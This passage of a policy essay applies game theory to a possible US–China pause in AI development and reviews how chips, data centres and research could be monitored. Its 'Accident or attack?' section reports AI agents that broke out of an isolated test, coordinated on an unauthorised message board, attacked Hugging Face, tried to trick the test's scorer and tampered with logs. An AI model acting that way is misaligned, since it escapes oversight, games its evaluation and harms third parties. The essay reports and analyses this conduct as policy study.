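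Even past the threshold, a pause can still be hard to reach. At a 35% risk, a country that pauses instead of racing gains only 0.05 if its rival also pauses, and loses 0.55 if its rival races, so it should pause only if it is at least 92% sure that its rival will too. If any race carried a 60% risk, whether one country raced or both, being 13% sure would be enough. With the payoffs Katzke and Futerman use for their trust dilemma (10 for a mutual pause, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for pausing alone), a country would need to be only 11% sure. All of these games are Stag Hunts, so we can't infer from that label how much reassurance the two governments would need.

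In the Chicken row, a race between two countries is so dangerous that each would rather give way than join it. A country would therefore struggle to deter cheating by threatening to resume its own programme, because carrying out the threat would leave it worse off.

Deadlock requires both of the beliefs in its row. A mutual race would be worth 1.96 if each country expected 90% of control but the risk in a two-sided race stayed at 40%, and 1.6 if the risk fell to 20% but each expected only half of the control. Both are worth less than a pause. At a risk of 20%, a country prefers a mutual race to a pause only if it expects racing to give it more than 78% of control. Two countries cannot both get that much, so if both prefer to race, at least one is wrong about its share.

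In Gan's model the shares add up to one, and a country gets the same share from a pause as from a race. A pause is then always better than a mutual race, since it lowers the risk and the cost. A country would prefer the race only if it expected a larger share from the race than from the pause.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) makes a similar argument about war. Fighting harms both sides, so if two rational states agree about who would probably win, there should be some settlement that both prefer to war. In the AI example, suppose the United States really would get 90% of control in a race with a 20% risk. It would reject a pause that gave each side half. But a pause that left it with 90% would be worth 3.94 to the United States and 1.06 to China, compared with 2.88 and 0.32 for the race. Both would gain, although China might find such terms humiliating.

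Fearon explains why states often miss such settlements. Each state knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and each has a reason to exaggerate to get better terms. A settlement can also fail because one side would later have an incentive to break it. The first problem seems likely to be severe in AI. A government that wanted to prove it was ahead might have to reveal what its best systems can do, which could help its rival catch up.

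### What the two governments seem to believe

Governments act on the payoffs they think they face. In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, the concluding essay of the 1985 collection, Axelrod and Keohane wrote that perceptions are "always significant and often decisive". In 1914, many European leaders and generals mistakenly thought that attacking first would bring a quick victory, and that belief shaped what they did that summer. If an AI race carried a 50% risk of catastrophe but both governments put it at 5%, they would behave as if they were in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Abraham and colleagues argue that the two countries' incentives will favour cooperation only if both come to believe that the risks exceed the advantage of being first.

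Asia Times (2026) reported that in July 2026 President Donald Trump called AI "probably the biggest thing anybody's ever seen" and added, "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win." His administration was preparing for talks with China on regulating powerful models that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, disrupt labour markets and change the military balance. Trump's remark implies that coming second would be much worse than winning. The planned talks imply that his administration also saw shared dangers, but they do not show that it thought those dangers serious enough to justify giving up the lead.

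*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a speech in which President Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, but admits that outsiders find the remark hard to interpret. Other Chinese figures have played down the value of building the best model. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June 2026 that the country's greatest advantage was its many factories, industries and uses for AI. He expected the real winners to be the companies that put AI to work. If China's leaders agree, they see less difference between A and B in the RAND model, and so have less to gain from racing.

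But Zhu does not speak for the government. A commentary in the state newspaper *Global Times* that July said the contest with the United States was moving to "more specific and hard-fought fronts", and that China would earn its place in setting AI's rules and standards if it kept to its own path of development. This sounds more like a government that expects to do well in a long competition than one that wants to end it.

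Public statements are also weak evidence of what leaders believe. A government that would welcome a pause may pretend to be happy to race in the hope of better terms, and one that has no intention of pausing may talk about shared dangers to look responsible. The statements make it unlikely that either government regards AI as harmless, but they don't show whether either would prefer a reliable pause to a race it hoped to win.

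### Relative gains

So far, we have assumed that each country cares only about its own payoff. The political scientist Joseph Grieco objected to this assumption in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), a realist critique of Keohane, Axelrod and their colleagues. He argued that they had misunderstood how anarchy affects states. In his view, a state fears being cheated, but it also fears that a partner that keeps its promises will gain more from the deal and may use that advantage against it later.

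Grieco expressed a state's satisfaction with an outcome as U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much it minds falling behind. He expected k to be larger between long-standing adversaries than between allies.

Under this formula, a Stag Hunt can turn back into a Prisoner's Dilemma. When both countries pause or both race, their payoffs in the example are equal, so k makes no difference. A country that races alone also enjoys being ahead. In the Stag Hunt with a 35% risk, it gets 2.45 and its rival gets 0.45, so its satisfaction is 2.45 + 2k, which exceeds the 2.5 from a mutual pause when k is above 0.025. If any race carried a 60% risk, k would have to be above 1.3, meaning a country would mind falling a point behind more than losing a point itself. A little rivalry can therefore undo a borderline Stag Hunt, but it takes much more when both sides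 think racing is very dangerous.

Even a state that cares a great deal about its position must survive to benefit from it. Katzke and Futerman quote the political scientist Nathan Sears, who pointed out that no state can outlive humanity. A government should therefore want to avoid a catastrophe that would destroy both sides, even on realist premises.

Relative gains also affect the terms of a pause. A freeze at present capabilities would stop both countries, but it would also keep the follower from catching up. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist whom Asia Times quoted before the September 2026 summit, accused the United States of seeking global AI rules that would lock other countries into permanent disadvantage. According to Chen, China's real concern is access to technology and looser export controls, and he expected no American concessions on either. Such concessions could make a freeze fairer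 to China, but they would also help it close the gap that American officials want to keep.

Two other political scientists replied to Grieco in 1991. Duncan Snidal agreed that relative gains can prevent cooperation between two states, but showed that they matter much less when there are more states. Suppose a deal gives A one point and B two. If A and B are the only states, A falls a point behind. If there are eight others that get nothing, A's nine rivals gain only about 0.2 points on average, so the deal improves A's position overall. A state that refused every unequal deal would fall behind those that accepted them.

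Robert Powell asked why states should care about relative gains. In his model, states care only about how well they do themselves, but one that gets ahead may be able to use its advantage to attack. States therefore have to worry about who gains more if war could be worth the losses. If the losses would be too great, a rival's larger gain does them little harm, and they can cooperate.

Snidal's argument offers little reassurance about AI, because only the United States and China are close to the frontier. More competitors might not help anyway, because his argument applies to deals such as trade agreements, whose benefits go to the members. A pause in AI development would lower the risk of catastrophe for everyone, and the two leaders would lose ground to any third country that kept developing AI. At present, such countries are probably too far behind for this to matter much in a short pause.

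It is less clear whether a state could use a lead in AI to military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that ASI would be decisive only if it arrived as a sudden leap and undermined a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. As long as both countries could still retaliate, a war would be ruinous for the leading state too, and Powell's argument suggests that they could tolerate some difference in their gains. A lead might still be useful for cyberattacks that stopped short of war, so nuclear deterrence would not entirely remove the worry about unequal gains.

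If either government comes to expect that AI will defeat nuclear deterrence, relative gains will matter a great deal, even before such a system exists. But Katzke and Futerman derive the dangers of racing from this same expectation. It makes governments more eager to win and more afraid of losing, but it also increases the risk of war and the harm from a loss of control. Governments that believe in a decisive advantage will therefore want restraint only if they take those dangers as seriously as the advantage.

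## Does the AI race leave enough future for retaliation to matter?

Even if the United States and China would both prefer a reliable pause to a race, each might gain by breaking the pause. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, retaliation deters this only if the players give enough weight to later moves. In their 1985 essay, Axelrod and Keohane list four factors that make this "shadow of the future" effective: long time horizons, regular stakes, reliable information about others' actions, and quick feedback when those actions change. The last two affect whether a government notices a breach in time to respond, while the first two affect whether its response can hurt the other side enough to deter a breach.

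Stakes are regular when no single move matters much more than the others. Suppose two players in Axelrod's tournament game have a discount parameter of 0.9. A player who defects once against Tit for Tat and then returns to cooperating gains 2 points immediately and loses 3 on the next move, which are worth 2.7 points now. If the stakes on one move rose to more than 1.35 times their usual level, the immediate gain from defecting would exceed the later loss. Grim Trigger, which responds to a single defection by defecting forever, would deter the defection until the stakes were nine times as high as usual.

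### Germany in 1914 and the debt talks of the 1980s

Axelrod and Keohane illustrate these two factors by comparing the outbreak of the First World War with the debt negotiations that Lipson studied. In 1914, some German leaders thought that a continental war would solve Germany's security problems permanently. If they were right, their enemies would be unable to retaliate afterwards. The opening move also had unusually high stakes, because the side that attacked first hoped to catch the other before it fully mobilised.

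The banks that lent to Mexico, Brazil and Argentina also faced some high-stakes moments, such as deadlines for rescheduling loans, but no bank could end the game with one move. The banks expected to deal with one another for years. The borrowers were large countries that might become rich, so a bank that treated them badly could lose profitable business later. The borrowers would have had even more influence if they could have convincingly promised to reward the banks that helped them, but their governments could not bind their successors.

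An AI agreement has the same weakness. President Trump's term ends in January 2029, so he cannot guarantee how the United States would respond to a violation in 2030.

The German leaders were wrong about the war, which lasted more than four years and ended in Germany's defeat. Retaliation was possible, but it could not deter them because they did not expect it.

States can sometimes keep the stakes regular by dividing a large move into smaller ones. Oye includes this among the ways to lengthen the shadow of the future. In Axelrod's example, Israel withdrew from the Sinai after the 1973 war in stages matched to Egyptian steps towards normal relations. Each side could stop if the other did, and neither had to risk everything at once.

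### Could one move end the AI race?

The argument that AI resembles 1914 starts with AI being used to do AI research. Better systems speed up research that produces still better systems, so a small lead could grow into a very large one. A state with such a lead might be able to disable its rival's computers, weapons or AI programme before the rival could respond.

Gan models a period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline scenario, a country working at full speed gets through this period in 18 months. The first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half only about 3. A rival on the same path but six months behind would be less than a third of the way through when the leader finished.

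A long future would do little to deter a state from trying to win outright, because it raises the value of permanent victory as well as the harm from permanent punishment. Suppose that defecting in Axelrod's game might leave the other player unable ever to retaliate, so that the defector gets 5 points on every later move. If the attempt fails, both players defect forever. With a discount parameter of 0.9, the attempt has a higher expected score than continued cooperation if its chance of success is above 44%. With a parameter of 0.99, the threshold rises only to 49%, and it never exceeds 50% however patient the players are.

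### Is AI research speeding itself up?

The AI company Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Kwa (2026) argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase means coding agents have more than doubled what individual researchers there can do.

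There is also evidence that the models themselves are improving faster. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen data after the first stage of its training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, analysed the results for 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. It found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, loss falls as much in just over seven weeks as it used to in a year.

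This acceleration may have a cause other than AI doing the research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, on LessWrong, points out that it began around the time of an OpenAI model called Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described as the product of two years of research coming together. OpenAI had also struggled to scale up pretraining during those years, so it may have fixed the problem and then used methods and computing power it had already accumulated. If so, the rapid improvement might not last. gw treats this as the default explanation rather than a proven one, which seems right, since a few months of data are not enough to tell a burst of delayed progress from a lasting change.

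Pretraining loss also misses part of AI progress. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

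For one country to pull away permanently, the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to keep getting stronger. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides this feedback into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks the evidence for the first step is much stronger than before, and that extra labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress. But researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and a shortage could still limit the second step. Davidson therefore expects AI to automate research sooner than he used to, but considers runaway progress "far from inevitable".

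Even very fast progress would not show that the leader was pulling away from its rivals. If two countries speed up equally, the follower stays the same number of months behind, although each month represents a larger difference in capability. nostalgebraist (2024) compares companies in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still active in November 2026. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and it took the lead. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, and Anthropic caught up. This is evidence against the idea that every lead compounds, but both companies are American, and AI did less of the research when OpenAI took the lead.

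### Why the game might continue

A follower can learn from the leader's published research, hire people who know its methods, or steal those methods. Gan calls this diffusion. In his baseline scenario, the follower is six months behind, and diffusion supplies 81% of its initial progress. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to copy as it got closer. Gan inferred the 81% from the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measuring it.

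Diffusion also makes it hard for a follower to win by cheating. Suppose the two countries agree to a 36-month pause, and the follower secretly keeps working while the leader waits. In Gan's model, the follower overtakes the leader's frozen systems, but it then has nobody to learn from, and its own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same level. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the end of the period first, in month 39.6. A temporary lead would therefore end the game only if the follower could use it to do lasting damage.

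Nuclear weapons make such damage harder to inflict without suffering retaliation. With the discount parameter still at 0.9, the chance of success needed to justify an attempt to win outright would rise from 44% to 91% if failure led to a payoff of −20 on every later move instead of 1. A government would need to be very sure that its AI could prevent nuclear retaliation. As Katzke and Futerman argued, only a sudden leap to superintelligence seems likely to provide such an advantage.

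The comparison between AI and 1914 therefore depends on one side gaining a lead that grows faster than the technology spreads to its rivals and that defeats nuclear deterrence. The evidence from 2026 makes rapid automated research more plausible, but it does not show that a lead would do either. A mistaken belief could still do great harm, as it did in Germany.

### The agreement clock

A country can be able to retaliate but still act too late. Gan models the response window, the time a country has to answer a secret advance before the advance becomes decisive. He finds that this window shrinks during a pause even if both sides comply.

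Suppose that monitoring produces evidence of cheating at an average rate of m findings per month, and that the response window is t months. The chance of a finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mt). If it comes in time, the other country resumes its own programme and both get DD. If not, the cheater gets DC. Cheating is therefore worth DD + e^(−mt)(DC − DD) on average. A country has no reason to cheat if this is no more than CC, which gives:

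m ≥ ln[(DC − DD)/(CC − DD)] / t

With Gan's illustrative payoffs (2.5 for CC, 3.2 for DC and 1.0 for DD), the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. If the window is 12 months, m must be at least 0.032, or about one finding every 31 months. Monitoring at that rate would catch a cheater within the window only 32% of the time. That is enough because a cheater loses 1.5 if caught and gains only 0.7 if not.

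Both countries also have to accept the monitoring. Gan assumes that it lowers each country's payoff by 27m, where m is the monthly rate of findings. The pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. At that rate, monitoring can deter cheating only if the response window is at least 6.9 months.

The window starts at 12 months, but both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more of it and catches up with the frozen leader sooner, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed. The table shows the agreement over time. The payoff from pausing is calculated after subtracting the cost of the minimum monitoring, and the payoff from racing is 1.0.

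| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff from pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.9 months in month 18.9, the last date at which a review could renew the agreement. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

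In Axelrod's game, players who know when the game will end can lose their reason to cooperate from the first move. Gan's deadline does not necessarily have this effect, because the threat of being caught within the current window deters cheating even if no cooperation will follow. But Gan gives the pause the same value at every review and does not model repeated renewals. If both governments expected the agreement to collapse after 19 months, they might value it less from the start, and it could end sooner than he calculates.

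It is also easier to deter a country that weighs its chances than to protect against one that cheats anyway. Even at the start, the most monitoring the two countries would pay for leaves a 51% chance that a secret advance would succeed. This agreement would not reassure a government that considered even one such success intolerable.

### What changes the date

The next table shows how far the date moves when Gan changes one part of the example at a time.

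| Change | Last date at which the pause is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress, not 81% | Month 2.5 |
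| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

The model ends at month 31.8 because after that, the 36-month pause would finish before a cheater could catch up.

More equal rivals have less time to respond. A follower that relies on its own research does not slow down as it approaches the leader. If it had the leader's computing power but was six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible even then, at least at the start, because the agreement would need a window of only 3.45 months.

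If two countries have equal capabilities, a cheater has no gap to close and moves ahead immediately. Whether a pause can hold then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If it took a lead worth 12 months of progress at the initial full speed, the pause could be sustained until month 12.4. If six months of progress were enough, no agreement could start. Some proposals would wait for China to catch up so that the two sides can negotiate as equals. That might make the terms fairer, but in this model it also makes them harder to enforce.

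These dates are not forecasts, because they depend on Gan's assumptions about the payoffs, the cost of monitoring, the growth of computing power and the time available to answer a breakout by the leader, which he fixes at 12 months. He also assumes that every finding is true and public. The shrinking window is a more general result, because it occurs whenever computing power keeps growing while capabilities stand still. In this model, a treaty that stopped both countries from adding chips as well as from training stronger models would keep the window from shrinking.

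Greater danger gives both countries more reason to want a pause, but it can also make the threat that would enforce the pause unbelievable. In the scenario that supplies Gan's figures for AI development, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, compared with 40% in the agreement example. With that scenario's risks, the leader would at first rather let a cheater go ahead than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes restarting less dangerous, and the agreement is supportable from month 6.1 until month 10.4.

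### A longer future makes bargaining harder

Two states have to settle on the terms of an agreement before they can enforce it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that the theory of cooperation had neglected this step. Many versions of an arms or trade treaty might leave both sides better off, but each side prefers different terms. In his model, states first bargain over the terms and then play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to enforce them.

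A longer future makes a deal easier to enforce. But it also gives each state more reason to hold out for better terms, because it will benefit from them for longer and loses less by waiting. Suppose there are two possible deals, one giving state A 1 point a year and state B nothing, and the other giving B the point and A nothing. Until one state accepts the other's preferred deal, each loses 5 points a year. If they discount the future by 10% a year and do not settle immediately, they take an average of one year to agree. At 5% the average is two years, and at 1% it is ten.

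Fearon thinks this explains the early nuclear arms race better than a simple Prisoner's Dilemma does. Both superpowers expected to face each other for a long time, which should have helped them cooperate. But in June 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting enough in return. He saw the arms race as costly but expected the Soviets to give way first.

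American and Chinese leaders could reason similarly about AI. An American government that expects export controls to widen its lead has reason to wait, and so does a Chinese government that expects to catch up. Both could want a pause and still race for years while each holds out for better terms. Outsiders might easily mistake this for Deadlock.

In Fearon's model, states do not bargain seriously if they expect that nobody could enforce an agreement. If governments did not negotiate seriously over AI, an observer could therefore not tell from that alone whether they were holding out for better terms, doubted that monitoring could work, or had no interest in a pause.

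The model's main weakness is that it allows only two deals. Real negotiators can propose compromises, and Fearon acknowledges that in some models with many possible deals, the states agree immediately. He also found it too hard to measure how patient governments are, so his historical cases illustrate the argument but don't test it very strictly.

Deadlines give him some further support. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions only in May 1967, shortly before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. Fearon's model also predicts that states will settle sooner if the gains from an agreement are temporary. A pause that both governments expected to last 18 months would give them less reason to fight over its terms than a permanent one. Gan's clock could therefore make an agreement easier to reach, though it makes it harder to keep.

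## Could AI rivals detect a violation and punish the violator?

Gan's agreement works because a country that catches its rival cheating knows whom to blame and can restart its own programme in response. Axelrod and Keohane argued in their 1985 essay that reciprocity sustains cooperation only if players can identify defectors, can focus retaliation on them, and have enough long-run reason to punish them. If any of these conditions is missing, the players have a sanctioning problem. This problem is usually worst in large groups, but it could also arise in an AI agreement between two governments, because companies, smugglers and AI agents can break the agreement too, and much of what it would restrict happens inside computers.

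### What monitored chips can reveal

Most proposals for monitoring AI start with chips, because training the most capable models takes thousands of them and very few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

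In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say monitors have to check both that declared chips did what their owner says and that nobody has a large stock of undeclared ones. For declared chips, monitors could rerun a sample of the reported work to see whether the results match, or compare a data centre's power use with the work it reported. They could also interview staff and encourage whistleblowers. Interviews and whistleblowing are available now, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A determined state could probably still get around the technical methods, which need much more research.

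*Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a second processor to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor could prove to outsiders that the chip had followed a rule, such as staying out of a prohibited training run. Both rival governments would have to trust the device, and each might suspect the other of hiding a backdoor in it. One solution is to use two such processors, one from each side, and lock the chip if they disagree.

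Aarne and Petrie would also test one finished device in every 1,000. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 100 devices the chance falls below 10%, and with a single device it is 0.1%. Sampling therefore protects fairly well against a large secret training run, but it would almost certainly miss a single compromised device, which might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

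Response times can also help to verify where a chip is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes measuring how quickly a chip answers a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This method does not help while chips are in a warehouse or on a ship.

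Inspectors can visit data centres without any new technology, but they can be fooled. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men illegally shipped servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A government could stage a more convincing deception.

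### Hidden data centres

Monitoring declared chips is little use if a country can train its models somewhere else. Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding undeclared sites the hardest part of enforcement, because smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings. In one test they cite, software searching satellite images found every data centre in the sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one.

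The next table gives the size of data centres in H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. The last two columns are calculations based on each chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum. Proposed treaties would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Outside estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

| H100s | Power (megawatts) | What outsiders could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
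|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | A very large site | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 | Cooling equipment unusual for the building's size | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 790 years |

A treaty with the highest limit on computing power would be fairly easy to police, since breaking it within a year takes a site that is hard to hide, but the strictest limit could be broken with hardware that fits in a shipping container. Algorithms keep improving, so a dangerous model will need less computing power each year, and a treaty meant to prevent such models would have to keep lowering its limit.

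These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Researchers using public sources have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think they could trace many of the rest, but would still be unable to account for roughly a million. Intelligence agencies may know more.

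### Research leaves fewer traces

A country can also improve its AI without a large training run, by finding better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the innovations behind them had been developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

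But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which are worth using. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored chips and look for undeclared methods. A secret project could still make discoveries, but would have trouble using them on the largest clusters.

At a permitted site, a company allowed to run existing models for customers could use the same chips to run AI agents that design better models. Software could screen what the agents read and write, but the agents might disguise their work, and outsiders would need proof that the screening covered every chip. Inspectors could also work at the company full-time, as American regulators have done at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978.

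Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best defence against secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowing works best while a project needs many skilled people. If AI systems come to do most of the research, a secret project will need chips but very few staff, so fewer people could report it.

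Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, mostly because people and companies tend to obey the law. This seems plausible for ordinary companies, but is little reassurance about a project run by the government that is supposed to enforce the ban.

### Inspections can endanger the inspected

Governments often refuse better inspections, even though these might make a treaty work. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this by a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side could exploit what it learns.

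To illustrate their model with invented numbers, suppose lasting peace is worth 100 in total to two states. If they fight now, the monitoring state gets 70, the other gets 20, and the remaining 10 is lost. In each period, the other state can spend 1 trying to arm in secret, with a 10% chance of success. Once armed, it would get 80 from a fight. If the discount parameter is 0.99, a deal can deter it only if the monitoring state has at least a 44% chance of noticing an unfinished attempt in any given period. If spies and satellites give it that chance, the deal needs no inspectors. Otherwise inspections have to make up the difference, but the monitoring state may also learn from them where to strike. If that raises what it could get from a fight above about 75, no division of the 100 will keep both states in the deal.

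Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Saddam still had something to hide.

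The trade-off also helps explain why the powers that limited battleships in 1922 never agreed on limits for aircraft. Factories that built civilian planes could switch to military ones, so only intrusive inspections could have verified such limits. Britain opposed these inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen.

Like aircraft, AI has both civilian and military uses, and the same chips serve customers, armies and researchers. AI is also harder to inspect safely. Someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, has the model itself, whereas an inspector who learns the layout of a missile base does not leave with a missile.

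The United States and the Soviet Union avoided the trade-off in the 1987 treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty relied on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a factory exit that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Aarne and Petrie's device would do something similar for chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording data only where a cluster connects to the outside world.

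Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the harm it does to security. In his example, no pause could start if monitoring cost twice as much. So if the harm to security were as large as the cost of those resources, it would prevent an agreement.

### Missiles and germs

Two arms treaties show that detecting violations depends heavily on what monitors have to look for. START, signed in 1991, reduced the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and the Soviet Union. Its 2010 successor, New START, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but covers hid the warheads' design. Satellites could do much of the remaining monitoring, because missile silos don't move and submarines are visible during construction and in port, even though they hide at sea. In early 2023 the American government accused Russia of breaking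 the treaty by refusing inspections, and Russia then suspended its participation. The United States withheld data in response, but both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded its weapons programme, partly inside an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the real cause but could not prove it, and a complaint to the UN Security Council would have met a Soviet veto. Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992, under President Boris Yeltsin.

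A biological weapons laboratory can be small and look much like one that makes vaccines, so inspectors would have needed very wide access. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and risked little by signing a ban without inspections. Neither government is likely to sign an AI agreement on those terms.

An agreement that limited only the largest training runs could work somewhat like START, because monitors would be counting large objects. A ban on research would be closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, and a government could break the ban for years before anyone had proof.

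### Accident or attack?

Even good evidence of what happened may not show whether anyone intended it. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, nobody intended the attack, which was a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test.

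METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They spent days trying to trick the software that scored the test, and also tried to tamper with its logs. Hugging Face announced the breach before the public knew who was responsible. OpenAI did not know at first either. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some compromised credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them.

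Suppose the target had been a Chinese AI company. Its staff would have seen a coordinated attack lasting several days and eventually traced it to a leading American company. The Chinese government could reasonably have suspected sabotage. If it had complained at once, American officials might have sincerely denied American involvement, and a week later the denial would have looked like a lie. Retaliation could then have started a feud, as a misread move can in Tit for Tat.

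Governments could agree to forgive accidents, but this would encourage them to disguise attacks as accidents. Investigators need access to the AI company's records and staff to tell the difference. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI redacted parts of their report. An American AI company seems very unlikely to give Chinese investigators even that much access. A channel for reporting incidents would help governments explain themselves quickly, but only if they knew what their companies' agents had done.

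### Chip controls as a punishment

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so it already has a way to hurt China's AI industry. But it designed these controls to slow China down, and they apply whether or not China shows restraint. A penalty that applies in every case lowers China's payoffs from cooperating and defecting by the same amount, so it doesn't change how much China gains by defecting instead of cooperating. To deter a violation, the United States would have to tighten the controls after one, or promise to relax them in return for compliance.

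The United States has changed its controls on chip exports to China several times, but not in response to how safely China develops AI. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and in July it allowed them again during negotiations over trade and rare earths. That December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25% of the revenue. A rule issued in January 2026 replaced a presumption against such exports with case-by-case review.

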